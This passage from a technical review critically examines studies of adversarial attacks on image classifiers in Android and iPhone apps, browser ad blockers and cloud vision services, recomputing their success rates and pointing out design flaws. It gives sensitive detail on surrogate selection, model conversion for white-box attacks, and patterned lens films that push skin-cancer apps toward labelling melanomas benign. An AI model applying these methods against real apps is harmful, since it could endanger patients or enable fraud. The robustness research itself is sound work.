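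But masking can't be the whole explanation. A surrogate with ordinary gradients should avoid the problem, yet Deng and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on unquantised models transferred poorly to quantised ones. Surrogates trained on the models' outputs also needed 32,500 outputs from quantised models to do as well as with 13,333 from unquantised ones. Earlier work by Bernhard and colleagues suggests that rounding may cancel some of the small changes inside the model. In Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's test, quantisation reduced the success of gradient attacks by only two to four points.

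Deng and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Lin, Gan and Han that reached a different conclusion about quantisation. They object that it covered only two networks, used budgets from 1/255 to 9/255 and quantised only the values passed between layers, whereas apps mostly quantise the weights. The objection to the budgets is weak, because Deng and colleagues' own experiment stopped at about 5/255, but the other two are stronger. Quantisation gives an outside tester reason to expect somewhat lower success rates, but these results don't support treating it as a defence.

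### Using a public model as the surrogate

A developer with few labelled pictures can start from a public model and retrain only part of it, a method called fine-tuning. The app's model then shares much of its structure, and often many of its weights, with the public model, which anyone can download and attack.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, used the similarity between app models and public models to choose surrogates. They found 267 TFLite models in 62,822 Android apps. Of these models, 182 were identical copies from Google's standard vision software. They compared the other 85 with models on TensorFlow Hub, a public Google collection, by matching the sequence of layers and then checking which layers had the same weights. Forty-three of the 85 shared more than 80% of their structure with a public model.

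The researchers used 11 methods to attack ten of these models, all based on Google's MobileNet, with ten pictures per model. Adversarial examples made on the matching public model succeeded 23% of the time on average, compared with 7% for those made on a random public model. The researchers call the matched attack "targeted", but they counted any wrong answer as a success.

The 23% is an average over strong and weak attacks. The Boundary attack succeeded 8% of the time, while an iterated gradient attack with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) succeeded 39% of the time. Cao and colleagues later attacked the same ten apps, and their comparison also implies a rate of about 39% for this method.

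Huang, Hu and Chen also found a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its public counterpart and the success of the matched attack. Errors that the models make without any attack may have inflated this correlation, because the paper doesn't describe removing misclassified pictures. On the model that identifies Pokémon, each of the 11 attacks from the random surrogate succeeded on exactly two of the ten pictures, and on the skin-cancer model, ten of the 11 succeeded on exactly three, as one would expect if the models had already misclassified those pictures. These two models are also the most similar to their public counterparts. Subtracting the random surrogate's success rate on each model from the matched attack's rate lowers the correlation to about 0.76, which is still substantial.

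The attacks from the random surrogate never succeeded on six of the models, but with only ten pictures per model, the 95% interval for the attack success rate on each extends up to 28%.

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) retrained the matching public model before using it as a surrogate. The retrained surrogate has only two categories. One is the correct category of the pictures under attack, such as melanoma, and the other is preferably the one that the app's model most often confuses it with. They retrained roughly the same layers that the developer did, so that the surrogate would resemble the app's model.

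In a laboratory test on flower pictures, attacks made with the matching public model alone fooled a fine-tuned MobileNetV2 14% of the time. Retraining the public model on two categories raised the rate to 36%, and choosing the most easily confused category raised it to 44%. On two larger networks, the same steps raised the rate from 4% to 22% and from 6% to 20%.

Huang and Chen then searched 63,112 Android apps and found 53 with fine-tuned models. They report successful attacks on 38 of them (71.7%), but this figure is not comparable with Deng and colleagues' 47.35%. They don't say what share of pictures had to fool an app for an attack to count as successful. They attribute the 15 failures to missing category names or too few pictures to train the surrogate, so those apps may be just as easy to fool. Some of the 53 apps also contain models that locate or outline objects, for which "wrong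 answer" needs a different definition.

The rates for three individual apps are more informative. Each comes from 50 pictures of a single category that the app had classified correctly.

| App's task | Category attacked | Successes out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Melanoma | 47 (94%) | 84% to 98% |
| Traffic signs | Stop sign | 38 (76%) | 63% to 86% |
| Banknotes | 500 rupees | 28 (56%) | 42% to 69% |

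Huang and Chen say that these rates are far above those of the 2021 method. For the traffic-sign and banknote apps, their stated improvements imply an earlier rate of 23%, which is the average over the ten models in the 2021 study. It can't be a result on the same 50 pictures, since 23% of 50 is 11.5, so the comparison for these two apps probably mixes different apps and pictures. The laboratory test is better evidence that retraining helps.

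The attacks are untargeted in the usual sense, although Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe them as producing targeted adversarial examples. The paper uses the phrase "targeted class" to mean the correct category of the original picture.

### Converting an app's model for direct attacks

Huang and Chen, like Deng and colleagues, treated TFLite models as hard or impossible to attack directly, even after extraction, because TFLite doesn't calculate gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues solved much of this problem with REOM, a program that converts the compiled model into a format that supports gradients. It replaces phone-specific operations with standard ones that give nearly the same results.

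The researchers extracted 244 TFLite models from 173,905 apps. Existing tools could convert 16 of them, and REOM converted 226. REOM's 18 failures all involved custom or outdated operations. For nine classifiers, the converted copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's.

Zhou and colleagues directly compared transferred and white-box attacks on these nine classifiers, some from apps and some from TensorFlow Hub. For the transferred attack, they fine-tuned a similar public model on pictures for the same task. They then ran the same attacks on this surrogate and on the converted copy, and tested the resulting pictures on the original phone model. They counted only pictures that the phone model had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the results for untargeted PGD.

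| Classifier | Surrogate (%) | Converted copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant disease | 1.96 | 100 |
| Skin cancer | 3.02 | 100 |
| Fruit | 4.02 | 99.55 |
| ImageNet categories | 10.23 | 99.65 |
| Sign language | 12.42 | 100 |
| Insects | 23.89 | 96.27 |
| Birds | 27.72 | 99.49 |
| Cassava disease | 30.86 | 99.87 |
| Plants | 41.40 | 99.92 |

The direct attack almost always worked, while the transferred attack had an average success rate of only 17%. The transferred attack's success rates also give a misleading ranking of the models. A tester with only those rates would conclude that the plant-disease classifier is about 20 times as hard to fool as the plant classifier, although a direct attack fools both nearly every time.

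The researchers' headline comparison, 10.23% against 89.03%, understates the gap on the ImageNet model because the first figure is for the surrogate with a change of size 1.0 and the second is for the converted copy with a change of only 0.01. With size 1.0 for both, the rates are 10.23% and 99.65%. The ImageNet model is an extreme case, since with size 0.01 the direct attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of pictures for four of the nine classifiers.

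These sizes are much smaller than the budgets in most of the other studies. Zhou and colleagues measure the total change to a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. For a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 12, roughly twelve times a limit of 1.0. Transferred attacks need larger changes than direct ones, so the small limit probably explains much of their poor result. On Cao and colleagues' fruit app, for example, transferred PGD succeeded 34.40% of the time with ε = 4/255, which allows a total change of up to 6.

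On the same scale, a change of size 0.01 allows at most six of the 150,528 numbers to move by a single brightness step, so an ordinary image file could barely store it. The 89.03% must therefore apply mainly to fractional values given directly to the model, which a customer can't submit.

### Different models in the iPhone and Android versions

An app with the same name on iOS and Android can contain different models on each. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022. They found 1,883 models in 334 of them and compared these apps with their Android versions.

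In 125 of the 334 pairs, or 37%, the two versions used entirely different models. In another 68, the Android version had no on-device model. All the models were the same in only 22 pairs. A closer study of 226 iPhone models suggests why the versions differ. The Android version used another on-device model in 58 cases, dropped the function in 55 and used a model on a server in 34. It shared the iPhone model in 45 cases. Researchers therefore can't apply a success rate measured on one system to the other without checking that the models match.

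When an app's iPhone and Android models match, the Android version can be an excellent surrogate. Many iPhone apps store their models in Apple's Core ML format, from which Hu and colleagues couldn't extract the weights. They chose ten Core ML models with readable Android counterparts, converted the counterparts so that they could calculate gradients, and used them to make adversarial examples with ten kinds of attack. They had checked beforehand that the apps recognised the original pictures.

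The altered pictures succeeded 72% of the time on the Android models and 70% on the Core ML versions, although the paper's introduction gives 75% for the latter. The two-point drop may come from the conversion between formats or from different versions of the model. These results suggest that a transferred attack can come close to a direct one when the surrogate is nearly identical to the target. The researchers could also try the 2021 method of matching a public model on eight of the ten models, where it succeeded about 35% of the time, compared with 69% for the twin.

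Hu and colleagues say the method applies to the 332 iPhone models (17.63%) that also appear in Android apps. But 270 of these use the same format on both systems, so researchers can read them on the iPhone without the method. Only the other 62 were Core ML versions of an Android model, about a tenth of the 638 Core ML models in the study.

The apps in these surveys date from 2022 or earlier, so the shares of protected, quantised and shared models may have changed since. Later work extracts other kinds of model. The tool *NeuroDeX* recovers models that developers have compiled into executable programs, which REOM may not be able to convert. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examines the hundreds of Core ML models that Apple's operating systems run, including those that analyse every photo in a user's library. It doesn't update the figures for apps, but the image models it covers process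 far more pictures than most apps do.

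## Tests through the phone's camera

Researchers measured the success rates in these surveys by feeding altered pictures directly into a model. Many customers, however, can only point a phone's camera at something. A tester with the same access can show the app an altered picture on paper or on a screen, or put something in front of the lens. The camera and the app then change the picture again before the model receives it.

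### What a camera does to a small change

Write K for everything that happens between the picture and the model: the printing or display, the light in the room, the lens, the phone's own image processing, the compression and the app's cropping. The model receives K(x') instead of x', so a physical attack on a picture with the correct label y succeeds if

g(K(x)) = y and g(K(x')) ≠ y

To meet the first condition, the tester must also photograph the unaltered picture. An app may recognise a rose in an image file but not in a photograph of that image on a monitor, and the attack does not cause that error.

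Blur weakens fine patterns most because it averages neighbouring pixels, as resizing does, but a broad patch that is eight brightness steps too bright survives. Dim light adds random noise. If the app crops the photograph to its centre, or the tester holds the phone at a slight angle, the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels the attack calculated it for.

These steps can change a classifier's answer even without an attack. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) fixed five phones in front of a monitor in a room with blackout curtains. They showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on the monitor, took 68,125 photographs of it from several angles, and ran the same MobileNetV2 classifier on every photograph. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right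 with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other.

To separate the causes, they took unprocessed photographs from two of the phones and varied one step at a time. When they saved each photograph at three levels of JPEG quality, 7.6% of the photographs were classified correctly at some levels and incorrectly at others. Results were mixed in the same way for 9.66% when they used four file formats, and for 14.11% when they used two image-processing programs to convert the photographs. The phones' processors and operating systems seemed to matter little.

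Even photos from a single phone can get inconsistent labels. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone, and the classifier labelled one photo "bubble" and the other "water bottle". A tester should therefore use the same phone for altered and unaltered pictures, and photograph some unaltered pictures twice to see how often the label changes without any alteration.

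### Printed pictures

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were the first to show that adversarial examples can still fool a classifier after being photographed. They attacked Inception-v3 with FGSM and two iterated methods, printed the adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. The model still misclassified a large fraction of them. The prints also fooled an open-source phone app that used a different classifier, an early example of a transferred attack on an app. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that the prints seem to work only in limited conditions, such as directly in front of the camera with little variation in light, distance and angle.

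Ordinary attacks did much worse in a later test. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), researchers altered six ImageNet pictures by at most 2 to 16 brightness steps, printed them and photographed them with an iPhone 13 Pro. They then straightened, cropped and classified the photographs. The model now recognised the pictures altered with FGSM and PGD, because distortions from the printer had destroyed the changes.

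The researchers then designed the attacks using the model's outputs on printed and photographed copies of the pictures. These attacks often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero but did poorly on the image files. The test used only six pictures, too few to estimate a success rate, but it matters to testers because it shows that an attack that fails on files may work through a camera, and vice versa.

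Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, found a smaller reversal when they compared two attacks. They built a web app that ran ResNet-50 on a Pixel 7 phone and classified what the camera saw. Their own attack is query-based. It uses the model's scores to decide where to draw thin coloured strokes, which cover about 1% to 2% of a picture. It succeeded on 99% of image files but on only 46% of photos taken by the app. IMPACT, an earlier attack that adds irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52%.

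The strokes in the main experiments were only one or two pixels wide, so blur may have weakened them more than it weakened the patches. But Gupta and colleagues call the test preliminary and don't give the number of photographs, so the gap between 46% and 52% could be due to chance. They also don't report how often the app misclassified photographs of unaltered pictures, so some of the errors may not be due to the attack. The conditions were also easy, since the phone was always 20 cm away and never tilted.

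### A patterned film on the lens

A tester can alter what the camera sees instead of editing pictures. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent film with a few small coloured dots over a camera lens. The dots are too close to the lens to be in focus, so they appear in the photograph as soft, faint blots that a user could mistake for dust.

A film with blots on it, placed over the camera lens, avoids much of the damage that a camera does to fine patterns, because the blots have no fine detail to lose. But the same blots appear in every photograph. An ordinary attack calculates a separate change for each picture, while the film has to work on pictures the tester hasn't seen, taken from different angles and distances. Researchers call a single change meant to work on many pictures a universal perturbation.

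Li and colleagues had full access to the target model, a ResNet-50, and chose a wrong label for each film in advance. They recorded 1,000 video frames for each of five combinations of object and wrong label, using a keyboard, a street sign and a coffee mug as the objects. On average, the model gave the chosen wrong label in 52.5% of frames, another wrong label in 20.7% and the right label in 26.7%.

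The physical results don't include a blank film or a bare lens, so they don't show how many of the errors came from blur or an awkward angle. Choosing the target label in advance makes up for much of this, because an ordinary smudge might make a street sign hard to recognise but would be unlikely to make the classifier label it a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames. The frames are not independent, however, and five videos of three kinds of object can't show how well the films would work on other objects.

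### Three skin-cancer apps

Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto, of the Kyushu Institute of Technology, tried a film of this kind on three skin-cancer apps and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025. They had no access to the apps' code, so they trained eleven surrogates on 10,015 public images of skin lesions and used them to design patterns of small dots. They then showed images of lesions on a monitor and photographed them through the apps, with and without a patterned film over the lens.

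The surrogates were trained on a public dataset rather than on the apps' outputs. Cao and colleagues' test included no surrogates of this kind.

Oda and Takemoto also tested patterns directly on image files, with random patterns as a control. The random patterns succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, so a 30% success rate for a calculated pattern would be weak evidence that the calculation helped.

Flinn (2025), in *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds*, summarised the physical results as success rates of 50% to 80% on melanoma across the three apps. The counts behind such percentages matter more than the range. The table gives image counts, derived from the published percentages, for two of the apps, DermoApp and SkiniveMD, with a film designed on a ResNet-18 surrogate.

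| Melanoma images | DermoApp | SkiniveMD |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong without the film | 33 (33%) | 12 (60%) |
| Wrong with the film | 83 (83%) | 17 (85%) |
| Clean-correct images | 67 | 8 |
| Clean-correct images that became wrong | 51 (76.1%) | 7 (87.5%) |
| Earlier errors that became right | 1 | 2 |

The two apps have almost the same error rate with the film, but very different error rates without it. DermoApp's error rate rose by 50 percentage points and SkiniveMD's by 25. SkiniveMD still has the higher attack success rate, because it recognised so few melanomas without the film. High baseline error rates are not unusual for such apps. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports that doctors tested every app they could find and measured an average accuracy of only 59%.

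The sample sizes also differ. The 95% interval for DermoApp's 51 out of 67 runs from about 65% to 85%, and the exact 95% interval for SkiniveMD's 7 out of 8 runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. The data therefore can't show which app is easier to fool.

The film may not have made SkiniveMD worse. Seven of its 20 answers went from right to wrong, and two went from wrong to right. If the film had no effect and each of those nine changes were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would be for the worse about 9% of the time. The film clearly made DermoApp worse, since 51 of its answers went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right.

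Unstable answers could also inflate the rate among clean-correct images. In the extreme case, if SkiniveMD answered at random and got 60% of melanoma photographs wrong with or without a film, about five of its eight clean-correct images would fail the next time, close to the seven that did. If DermoApp also answered at random, at its own error rate, about 22 of its 67 correct answers would become wrong and 22 of its 33 errors would become right. The actual numbers were 51 and 1, so instability can explain little of DermoApp's result. Photographing the clean-correct images a second time without the film would measure the instability directly.

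### Errors in one direction

The film hardly changed the apps' results for benign moles. A push towards the answer "benign" explains this better than a general loss of reliability, which should have affected moles about as much as melanomas. Such a push makes the apps misclassify melanomas they had recognised, but it doesn't change their answer for moles they had recognised. It can even correct an error, when an app had mistaken a mole for a melanoma.

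DermoApp's earlier errors on melanoma also suggest that the film did not change its answers at random. If the app had only two possible answers, random changes would have corrected wrong answers about as often as they spoiled right ones, which was 76.1% of the time. About 25 of the 33 earlier errors would then have become right, but only one did. This evidence is weaker if the app can name several diseases, because a wrong answer could then change to another wrong one.

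One fixed pattern often pushes a model's predictions toward the same few labels, even when the attacker did not choose those labels. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), researchers applied the same change to every image in ImageNet's validation set and found that most of the images received one of a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, so changing an image in almost any direction is likely to move it into one of those regions. "Benign" may be such a label for a skin-cancer app, because ordinary moles are far more common than melanomas.

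*FG-UAP* (2022) tested its universal patterns on their own as inputs to ImageNet models. Each model gave the pattern the same label that it most often gave to images altered with that pattern. The pattern seems to affect the label more than the picture beneath it does. A tester could try something similar with an app by photographing a blank grey screen through the film, although an app that accepts only photographs of skin may reject the image.

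Errors in one direction are easy to miss in an overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 people check a skin lesion with an app like DermoApp, and 50 of the lesions are melanomas. At the rates in the table, the film would raise the number of melanomas the app gets wrong from about 17 to about 42. If the answers for moles stayed the same, the total error rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. Evaluations should therefore report the success rate separately for each category, especially when one kind of error is much more dangerous than the other.

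### What the film test leaves open

The main article reports no physical results for a blank film or one with a random pattern. This is the most serious gap in the design, because any film can scatter light, reduce contrast and soften edges. Doctors recognise melanomas partly by their irregular borders and uneven colours, and a blank film might hide enough of these features for an app to classify them as ordinary moles, which would be the same one-sided error that the calculated pattern produces.

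The digital control helps only a little because its random patterns were on image files, while DermoApp's 76.1% was measured through a camera. That rate is three times the highest rate for random patterns, which suggests that the calculated pattern caused most of the effect, but subtracting one rate from the other would be meaningless. Testing a blank film and a few random ones, with the same images on the same monitor, would show how much the calculated pattern contributed. Choosing the wrong label in advance, as Li and colleagues did, is less useful here because an app that only separates dangerous lesions from harmless ones has just one wrong answer for each image.

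The rule for counting errors also favours the attack. Oda and Takemoto ran up to three trials for each image, and for two of the apps they counted an image as an error if any trial gave a wrong answer. With three independent trials, an app that misclassifies 45% of single photographs would have an error rate of 83% under this rule. The comparison with the bare lens is fair only if both conditions had the same number of trials.

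The apps don't use the same categories as the public dataset, so the researchers had to decide by hand which answers counted as correct for each kind of lesion. SkiniveMD classified only eight images correctly without the attack, so judging one answer differently would change the attack's success rate on that app by 12.5 percentage points.

Showing lesions on a monitor lets the researchers use lesions with known diagnoses and photograph each one with and without the film. But customers photograph skin, in whatever light there is, and a monitor adds glare and colour shifts that may cause some of the errors made without the film. The film could work better or worse on real skin, and the researchers can't tell which from this test.

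Huang and colleagues object to attacks with altered pictures because attackers seldom control what a user photographs. With a film, an attacker needs access to the user's phone only once, to fit it. Flinn notes that transparent films are common as protective covers, so the owner may not be suspicious. Phone owners could also use a film themselves, for example to support a false insurance claim.

### One photograph or many

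Some apps classify continuous camera video and combine many frames into one answer. The way an app combines frames can matter as much as how easily a single frame fools the model. The clearest evidence comes from cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on stop signs and speed-limit signs to hide the signs from the recognition systems of four commercial car models. They designed the stickers on public surrogate models because the cars' software is closed.

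The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The researchers had reproduced those attacks on public models with similar or better success than the original papers reported, so badly made stickers are unlikely to explain the low rate.

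They attribute part of the difference to memory. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it remembers it until the car has passed. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work every time the car could detect the sign. If the sticker works 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. Memory helps a fake sign, since the car needs to detect it only once.

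A phone app that keeps its most confident answer from a live view could behave similarly. It might recognise a flower from a few clear frames even if the attack fools it on most of the others, but one confident mistake could also leave the wrong name on the screen. Testers of such an app should score the final answer the user sees, and hold the phone in front of altered and unaltered pictures for the same length of time.

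## Tests of image recognition reached over the web

A website that identifies flowers in photographs can run its model in the visitor's browser or on a server, and the page may look the same either way. A tester can often tell which by loading the page, disconnecting from the internet and trying another photograph, because only a model running in the browser can still classify it.

### Classifiers that run in the browser

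TensorFlow.js, a common tool for putting a model in the browser, is a library for running models in JavaScript (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019). Developers usually train their models in Python, and they can use the library to bring them to the browser. The browser has to download the model before running it, so every visitor receives the file, as every user of a phone app does.

The best-known attacks on classifiers in browsers are on ad blockers. In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues attacked seven programs that recognise adverts by their appearance, including the neural network of Percival, which checks pictures as the Chromium browser draws the page. They altered adverts, the small logos that mark them, and ordinary page content, and reported success rates of 100%.

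These were white-box attacks. The researchers did not need a surrogate, because anyone can download an ad blocker and study its code. An advertiser can spend as long as necessary preparing a picture offline, while the ad blocker has to classify it almost instantly. Huang and colleagues' objection that attackers seldom control the picture is also weaker here, because advertisers and other strangers supply much of what a browser displays. In one demonstration, an altered picture in one person's Facebook post made the blocker hide another person's post.

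Published tests of transferred attacks on browser classifiers seem to be very rare, if any exist. The surveys of phone apps are probably the closest guide, since browser models, like those in phone apps, are small and open to inspection. But the surveys can't provide a success rate for attacks on browser models.

### Early tests of commercial services

A server's operator can store requests and block a customer who sends many slightly different versions of one picture, as query-based attacks do. This defence isn't reliable. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a query-based attack that needs only the top label and that Blacklight, a defence of this kind, never detected. A transferred attack sends each altered picture only once, so it doesn't produce the series of near-copies that such a defence is designed to detect.

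Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 and 2017 that transferred attacks could work on commercial machine-learning services. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also attacked a commercial service, found in 2017 that untargeted attacks transferred but targeted ones almost never did, and suggested attacking several surrogates at once. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues credit this early work but argue that it included too few observations for statistical tests, and they set out to provide enough.

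### A test of four cloud services

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. All four sell image recognition to developers, who send a picture and receive labels with scores. The researchers paid for ordinary access and told the companies about the experiment.

The researchers tested the services on two tasks. For object recognition, they chose ten ImageNet categories and drew 20 pictures from each at random. For gender classification, they used 100 photographs of men and 100 of women from Adience, a public collection of faces. Google didn't offer gender classification, so they tested only the other three services on that task.

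The surrogates differed in design, depth, and whether they were pretrained on ImageNet. Some learned from the original pictures, some from randomly rotated, flipped or recoloured copies, and some from adversarial examples. Combining these choices with nine attack algorithms gave 180 settings. Applying each setting to the same 200 pictures produced 36,000 adversarial images for each task.

The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, compared with 16 in most laboratory work on transferred attacks. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise was visible and describe the experiment as a stress test. They also used fairly large photographs because the services handle the tiny images used in laboratory work poorly. For example, AWS labelled a small handwritten zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but not "zero".

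### Deciding when a service is wrong

A laboratory model uses the test set's categories and gives one best answer, whereas a commercial service has its own vocabulary and returns several labels at once. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" (score 91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). A tester who checked only the top label would count an error, although all three labels are reasonable. A service may also use narrower words than the test set, such as "gun" and "knife" for pictures in the category "weapon".

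Because the services use different vocabularies, Mao and colleagues made a label mapping for each one. For each category, they read the labels the service gave to unaltered pictures and picked out by hand those that fitted. To handle the long lists of labels, they ignored any with a score at or below a threshold, σ. They measured each service's accuracy on unaltered pictures as σ rose, and chose a value that discarded as many doubtful labels as possible without losing much accuracy. The thresholds were 50% for Google and AWS, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores.

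If P is the service's answer, a list of labels l with scores s, and M(c) is the mapping for category c, then

c matches P if some label l in P has s > σ and is in M(c)

An altered picture is **misclassified** if its original category doesn't match the answer. It is **matched** if the answer does match the wrong category that the surrogate chose for the same picture. The two rates are

misclassification rate = misclassified pictures / all altered pictures sent

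matching rate = matched pictures / all altered pictures sent

A picture can be matched without being misclassified. Suppose a tester alters a photograph of a rose until the surrogate calls it a tulip, then sends it to a service with a threshold of 50%. The service returns this answer:

| Label | Score | Category in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | 97% | none |
| Tulip | 74% | tulip |
| Garden roses | 61% | rose |
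| Vase | 22% | none |

"Tulip" is above the threshold, so the picture is matched. "Garden roses" is also above it, so the picture isn't misclassified. If the score for "Garden roses" fell to 48%, the picture would be both matched and misclassified, even though the service would return the same labels. Lowering the threshold to 10% would then make it only matched again.

The mapping that determines which labels count as correct matters just as much. If the tester had accepted "Plant" as a correct answer for a rose, the attack would have failed as long as the service recognised any plant. Mao and colleagues point out that the misclassification rate will be too low if the mapping is too broad, and too high if it leaves out acceptable labels. Their own mapping for "baseball" included "sports", so an attack that made a service label a baseball image as tennis might not have counted as a success.

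Their method can also count a correct label as an error. They built the mappings using the labels that services gave to unaltered pictures, so a correct label that a service gave only to an altered picture would have been missing. It would be safer to pool the labels from altered and unaltered pictures and have someone sort them without knowing which pictures they came from.

### How often the attacks succeeded

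The table gives Mao and colleagues' average rates for object recognition over the 162 settings, out of 180, that used ResNet surrogates. The last column is from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Threshold | Misclassification rate | Matching rate | Misclassification rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
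| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages show what to expect from an attacker who picks a surrogate and an algorithm at random. They are not comparable with the attack success rate Q/T, because Mao and colleagues divided by every altered picture sent, including any that the service would have misclassified even without the alteration.

The weakest attacks give a rough idea of how many pictures the services would have misclassified without an attack. C&W, BL-BFGS and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Mao and colleagues found that these three attacks hardly transferred, yet their regression results imply an average misclassification rate of about 9% for the three across the four services, compared with 14% for all nine attacks. Most of that 9% is probably errors that the services would have made anyway. FGSM, one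 of the two best algorithms, averaged about 21%, so its real effect may have been nearer 12 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues discourage readers from using these rates to rank the services. The test covered only ten categories, and each service had its own mapping and one of two thresholds. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Alibaba has the lowest misclassification rate but nearly the highest matching rate.

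Gender classification avoids the problem of vocabulary because there are only two answers, but each service's error rate differed between pictures of men and women. Baidu misclassified 11.7% of the altered pictures of men and 6.9% of those of women. Alibaba misclassified more of the women (8.2%) than the men (4.9%). AWS had the lowest rates for both, at 3.6% for men and 2.8% for women.

### Noise that did better than many attacks

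For the noise test, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by the full 0.1. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns on each picture, stopping when one fooled the surrogate. Every service misclassified the resulting pictures at a higher rate than the average for the calculated attacks. The mean rate over the four services was about 29%, compared with 21% for FGSM.

They conclude that the total change to a picture, which Zhou and colleagues also measured, matters more than the largest change to any one pixel value. Random noise at full strength makes the total change as large as the budget allows. Across their attacks, the correlation between the total change and the misclassification rate was above 0.8. The correlation for the largest single change was at most 0.41, and it fell almost to zero once they controlled for the total change.

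A simpler explanation, based on Wang, Zheng and colleagues' objection to large budgets, is that noise of 25 brightness steps may make a picture hard for any model to recognise. The noise is an imperfect control because the researchers stopped at patterns that fooled the surrogate, and these may have been more harmful than ordinary noise. Still, the noise result casts doubt on how much of FGSM's success came from its calculated directions.

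### Laboratory findings that failed on real services

Mao and colleagues checked six conclusions from earlier laboratory studies. Three of them failed, two held in part, and one held.

Demontis and colleagues found that less complex surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. When Mao and colleagues attacked cloud services, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well as surrogates for object recognition. Among four VGGs, attacks from the 16-layer version caused a misclassification rate about 8 points higher than attacks from the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions. The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how unevenly a model's loss varies, while Mao and colleagues counted layers and weights.

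Studies disagree on whether VGGs are the best surrogates. Su and colleagues reported that attacks made on VGGs transferred to every kind of model, while those made on other networks rarely worked outside their own family. Mao and colleagues found no dominant family, but their own regressions leave some room for doubt. The regressions imply that FGSM averaged about 31% with the VGG surrogates and 21% with the ResNets. All the VGGs were pretrained on ImageNet, but that can't explain their lead, because pretraining slightly lowered the ResNets' rate. The two families were much closer for most other attacks, so the VGGs' advantage may depend on the algorithm. VGGs also did far better than other surrogates on the fruit app that Cao and colleagues tested, but that test used only one app and one attack.

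**Attacks transfer better when the gap in probability is larger.** Some attacks continue after the surrogate mislabels the image, until the wrong label's score is well ahead of the next highest. Earlier researchers measured this gap in the model's raw scores and recommended making it large. On AWS and Alibaba, a larger raw gap made no clear difference. The raw gap is a poor measure because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes it ten times as large without changing any label. When Mao and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities first, the success rate rose almost linearly with the gap.

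The conclusion that held was that FGSM transfers better than the iterated PGD, and PGD better than C&W. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM also transfers better than the basic iterated attack. On the services, FGSM may do better partly because it changes the image more in total.

Two conclusions held in part. The first was that a larger budget helps, since the total change mattered more than the limit on each pixel. The second was Liu, Chen and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never carry over. Mao and colleagues disagree because the matching rate was clearly above zero on every service. But in most settings the wrong label was whatever the surrogate gave the altered picture, rather than one the tester had chosen in advance.

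Some matches might also have occurred without the attack. DeepFool had the lowest average misclassification rate of the nine algorithms, yet its matching rate, about 8%, was among the highest. It pushes a picture into a nearby category, and services often return labels for similar things together. A picture of a rose may receive the label "Tulip" before anyone alters it. Checking the unaltered pictures for the same wrong labels would show how many matches were already there.

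Starting from a model trained on ImageNet made the surrogates about 5% more accurate and raised the matching rate by 2 points, but it lowered the misclassification rate by nearly 2 points. In gender classification, it raised the error rates for both men and women. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogate and target is hard to define and that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error.

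### Newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues point out that Mao and colleagues used only attacks published before 2017. Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision with all 23 of their later attacks and the basic iterative attack, using 100 altered pictures for each.

| Attack | Success rate on Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|
| Basic iterated attack (PGD) | 55% |
| MI-FGSM | 61% |
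| DI | 65% |
| Admix | 67% |
| IAA | 79% |
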